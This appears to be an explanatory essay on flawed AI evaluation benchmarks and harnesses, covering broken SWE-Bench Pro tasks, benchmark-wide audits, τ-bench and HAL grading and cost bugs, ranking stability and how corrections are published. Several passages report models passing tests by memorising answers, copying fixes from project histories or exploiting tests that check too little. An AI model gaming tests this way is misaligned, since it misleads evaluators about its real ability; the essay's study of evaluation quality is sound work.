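If all 82 tasks were impossible, a model could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, along with the version of the software that had added it. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the project during training. A model that has memorized the answer can therefore pass an unfair test that would fail a model relying on a careful reading of the task.

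OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety also moved its dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, expecting "a clearer signal of advanced coding capabilities", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the whole public set and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then examined those tasks. In one, Codex agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between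 the two.

Both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, so their lists share at least 163 tasks and together contain at most 286 different tasks. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so neither count includes anything the filter missed.

There were four kinds of fault: tests that were too strict, tests that checked too little, prompts that left out requirements, and prompts that misled. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that checked too little, the only one of the four that clearly raises scores. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%.

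A model can still pass a broken task. The best pass rate on Pro had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of broken tasks, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or 105 by the higher count. It may have guessed what the tests required, faced tests that were too easy, or found the answers somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. OpenAI did not publish scores with the broken tasks removed, so it isn't clear whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

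The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the entire set, in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The author reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

### Wider counts of flawed tasks

In the widest count, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They found a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor problems in another 15.1%.

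| Field | Tasks inspected | With a major problem |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| All nine fields | 34,285 | 25.7% |

This selection is broader than Zhu and colleagues' ten benchmarks. It combines benchmarks that five AI companies used in recent model releases with others from NeurIPS 2025, a large academic conference. It leaves out fields such as audio and robotics, and tests without a checkable right answer.

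The 25.7% figure is based on a model's findings, and people have checked only a few of them. In the sample of 56 major findings mentioned earlier, 73% were fully correct. If that rate held for all the major findings, about 19% of the tasks would have a confirmed major problem. This audit also read only the task files, a method that missed nearly half of the problems the same system found when it could also see records of runs. Incorrect findings make the total too high and missed problems make it too low, but neither error is known well enough to correct it.

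Many of the problems lie outside the harness. In mathematics, 65% of the findings concerned the instructions, while in safety about half concerned the grading, which often depends on a judging model. The high figure for safety tests is worrying because developers have less reason to question a result that makes a model look safe.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) audited the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in many subjects. It confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The faults were mostly in the questions and answers, so reading the harness code would not have exposed them.

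Counting faults task by task can miss the most damaging kind, a stub in code that every task shares. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports such a case in the released data of an earlier study. Each MBPP test defined a function, `check(candidate)`, but nothing called it. The verification step therefore passed every program that loaded, including all 533 reference programs and 252 buggy ones. When the replication called the tests, 507 of the reference programs and none of the buggy ones passed.

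This is the same mistake as in Fetanat's scorer, in a different project. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the second makes it harder to dismiss the first as one person's slip. The fault stayed hidden because all of the reference programs passed, as the people who wrote them would have hoped.

### From flawed tasks to changed scores

A flawed task affects a model's score only if the model would get a different verdict on the corrected version. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested two proving models on 20 faulty problems, before and after correction, from benchmarks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The models solved none of the original problems, which were impossible to prove. After the corrections, one model solved three and the other solved two, so the verdict changed on only 15% and 10% of the problems.

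Other problems in these benchmarks were easier than intended because the formal statement was weaker than the original question. Repairing such statements lowered pass rates. The two kinds of fault can partly cancel out, so correcting them may barely change the overall score even when many individual results were wrong.

A fault in shared code can have a larger effect. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) from its published records. One comparison, on τ-bench's airline tasks, was between Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark, and Generalist, HAL's general-purpose scaffold.

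τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, for example when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit without triggering that signal:

```
reward = 0
if conversation_ended:
    reward = compare(database, expected_database)
save(reward)            # an ungraded run looks like a failed one
```

As a result, τ-bench graded 98% of the Tool-Calling runs but only 51% of the Generalist runs. Liu graded the rest by applying the same rule to the saved records, without running any model. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, this raised the Generalist's average over nine models from 30% to 43%, so it tied with Tool-Calling instead of trailing by 13 points.

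| Model | Tool-Calling, regraded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |

An earlier section compared GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's scores with the do-nothing agent's 38%. That comparison was unfair to the models, because their scores came from the Generalist and were low partly because half of its runs never reached the grader.

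Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks that only required reading the database, which τ-bench passes whenever the database is unchanged. The correction treats the two scaffolds alike, but it also gives the Generalist the easy passes that the other scaffold already had. On tasks that required changing the database, the Generalist's score rose less, from 28% to 33%. In all 23 runs of those tasks that were regraded as passes, the agent had made the required change.

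HAL's costs were wrong too. The harness logged some model calls twice, once in an outer layer of code and once in an inner one, and added both to the total. This doubled the recorded cost in 44 of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could match to a log. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 instead of $74.99, and a reader would find either price believable.

A related fault produced false passes. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examines Chen's own harness, which called τ-bench's grader again after each session. The grader records the agent's result, then resets the database and applies the reference solution to get the expected result. It never restores the agent's version, so the first verdict was unaffected, but the second call compared the reference solution's result with itself.

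Over 4,320 runs, this gave a success rate of 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the rate was 65.5%. τ-bench's own runner does not make the second call, so the error is not evidence that scores from other harnesses are wrong. It shows that two pieces of code that work separately can together behave much like a stub that returns 1.

### What outsiders can check

Liu and Chen could recompute scores because they had complete records of the runs, which outsiders often lack. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out parts of scientific research. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. With the code alone, a reader can find a silent fallback but can't tell whether it ever triggered.

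The 24 systems were selected from 125 candidates, not sampled at random, and five of them work in fields such as chemistry. They are also research systems, and evaluation harnesses may differ. The release rates are among the survey's more reliable figures, because the two readers agreed more often about released files than about matters such as how autonomous a system was.

*Rollout Cards* inspected 50 popular repositories for training and testing models and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the score. Some counted failures as ordinary results, most dropped them without showing a count, and a few logged them elsewhere. If HAL had printed "51% graded" next to the Generalist's score, readers would have had an obvious reason to doubt the score.

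The older case of ROUGE suggests how far a fault in shared software can spread before anyone measures its effects. ROUGE rates a machine-written summary by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. It had been in use for about twenty years when Max Grusky, in *Rogue Scores* (2023), reviewed more than two thousand publications that used it. He concluded that thousands of papers had relied on nonstandard ROUGE packages with defects that produced wrong scores. Papers so rarely named their software that he found it nearly impossible to separate the wrong scores from the right ones. Today's evaluation frameworks are newer and more open, but many projects also share them.

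### Why the known cases are a poor sample

People mostly look for faults when something seems wrong, so the share of faulty benchmarks among those examined can be much higher than the share overall. Suppose that 20 of 100 benchmarks have a serious fault. Auditors examine 12 of these because their scores look strange, along with 8 of the 80 sound ones. They will report that 60% of the benchmarks they examined were faulty, although the true share is 20%. They will also miss the 8 faulty benchmarks whose scores look ordinary.

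*ReproRepo* (2026) collected 7,553 obstacles to reproducing the results of 1,149 machine-learning papers, or between six and seven per paper. It drew them from problems that users had reported on GitHub and mainly included projects with at least one accepted report, so we can't use it to work out how many papers had none. A project that nobody tried to run would also appear to have no faults.

Liu's audit is less subject to this bias because he did not start from known faults in HAL. Using only public files, he found four faults in two carefully maintained leaderboards within a few days. He argues that other leaderboards have similar faults because they are built in similar ways. This is reasonable, but he chose the two leaderboards himself, and a researcher who finds no faults in a leaderboard has less to publish.

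None of these counts include private harnesses. An AI company may use an internal test to decide whether a model is safe to release, and outsiders can't check the test's code or transcripts. This means they can't report faults in it, as users did with about 300 issues in OSWorld, but the company may pay a team to maintain it. There is no evidence on which effect is stronger, so the fault rate of private harnesses may be higher or lower than that of public ones.

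### Do rankings survive?

A common reply is that readers mostly use scores to compare models, and a ranking can be right even if every score in it is wrong. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes the general case in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, where he argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks because they tend to hold on new data while accuracy figures do not.

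The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* reports that Recht and colleagues built a new set of test images in 2019. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed.

The formula for faulty graders shows when the same should be true of a harness fault. If a grader has the same false pass rate a and false fail rate b for two models with true rates s₁ and s₂, the gap between their reported rates is

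r₁ − r₂ = (1 − a − b)(s₁ − s₂)

If a and b are the same for both models and add up to less than 1, the gap between the models shrinks but the better one stays ahead. But when the error rates differ between models, the worse model can score higher. For example, a grader might never pass wrong answers but reject 15% of one model's right answers and 5% of another's. If the models' true rates are 60% and 55%, the first would score 51% and the second 52%.

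Unlike Recht's new images, which were the same for every model, many harness faults affect models differently because they depend on how a model writes, how long it reasons or how it ends a conversation. Hugging Face's old parser penalised models that put answers in a box, and replacing it changed the whole top 20 for mathematics. Correcting Chen's harness lowered one agent's score by 24 points and another's by 34, and changed which agent ranked first.

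Still, most comparisons survive. Liu counted the pairs of entries whose order changed in two cases:

| Correction | Pairs compared | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Grading every run on HAL's airline tasks | 351 | 48 (14%) |
| New grader for τ²-bench's banking tasks | 136 | 4 (3%) |

Reversals are most likely between entries with similar scores, which are often the ones readers care about. The four reversed pairs in banking moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. UTBoost's stronger tests for SWE-bench had a similar effect on a crowded leaderboard. The order is probably reliable for comparing this year's models with those of two years ago, but it isn't reliable for choosing between the top three.

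Hardt himself says the argument is weaker for language models. Their developers train them on different and mostly unknown data, so a weaker model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Rankings that combine many tests are also less stable, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that AI benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

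For some uses, a correct ranking is not enough. OpenAI uses evaluation results under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model's abilities are dangerous. That judgment depends on what the model can do, which a ranking alone doesn't show.

### What a good correction contains

Liu reported the faults to HAL on 3 September 2026, and within five weeks the maintainers had reproduced them and added notes to the leaderboard. In one note, they described the Generalist's scores as lower bounds that readers should not compare directly with the Tool-Calling scores. But in early November the leaderboard still showed the old scores and costs. In terms of the four quantities, these are published scores known to be wrong, with a warning but no correction.

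A full correction lets a reader work out which numbers to stop using and what to use instead. With Liu's figures, an entry for the HAL fault could look like this:

```
affected:    Generalist rows, τ-bench airline
fault:       runs that never formally ended counted as failures
extent:      49% of Generalist runs
old score:   30% (nine models, 41 tasks)
new score:   43%
method:      saved runs regraded, no new model runs
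grader:      same τ-bench version as before
```

The line on method matters because some repairs require new runs. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) separates repairs that change what the model saw from those that don't. If only the answer key or the grader changes, the maintainers can rescore the saved replies. If the repair changes the question or restores missing text, they must run the models again, because the saved replies answer a different question. Rescoring could fix HAL's fault, but not the BBQ results, because the options never reached the models.

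Changes between grader versions can also make scores incomparable. When τ²-bench's maintainers put out release 1.0.1, they warned users that new banking scores were not comparable with old ones and published the scores before and after the change. An earlier release changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks without such a warning. When Liu regraded 800 old airline runs under the new criteria, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Release 2.0.0 puts old and new results on separate tabs.

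Regrading can replace correct scores with wrong ones. For four files of telecom runs, τ²-bench's regrading command failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the environment without some of its tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command still printed them as results.

*SciCode-Verified* (2026), a repaired version of the scientific programming benchmark SciCode, has unusually thorough records. Its log gives the problem, the old and new text and the reason for every change. A program checks that the release contains every logged change and no others, then reruns the reference solutions. A second reviewer also tries to refute each repair, and some repairs were rejected this way. The rerun found 69 groups of expected values that differed from the original release, 64 of them because of logged changes. The other five, which the log alone would not have revealed, differed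 because identical code gave different results in newer software.

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a paper on an agent that answers business questions from a database, lists six faults in its own scoring harness, four of which the team found after it had reported results internally. Three were wrong denominators. For example, the cost per correct answer counted refusals as correct, which understated the cost for systems that often declined to answer. Two corrections changed reported values, so the team gave the benchmark a new version number. For the later corrections, it confirmed that the main scores stayed exactly the same.

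A correction can be useful before every problem is fixed. *HLE-Verified* publishes its 689 uncertain questions as a separate set instead of guessing at answers. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its results page. It also states there that it uses only 484 of the 500 tasks and that it changed its scaffold substantially in February 2026.

Auditors also need to correct their own work. Liu's first report to HAL missed 73 Generalist runs that the grader had scored, because he had looked for traces of grading only at the end of each record. He posted a correction in the same discussion. *Auditing the Audit* describes a more complete failure, in a test of whether small changes to a question's format affect a model's score. On TruthfulQA, nearly all the changes altered the prompt produced by an old piece of code, but the scorer used newer code, where none of the changes had any effect.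 The model never saw the changes, so anyone who ran the test would have concluded that it was perfectly robust to them.

Notes on a website don't reach people who have already downloaded the data or copied a score into a paper. Liu therefore suggests including a machine-readable file of known errors in the dataset. A script that loads the old runs could then check the file and stop before it uses an affected record.
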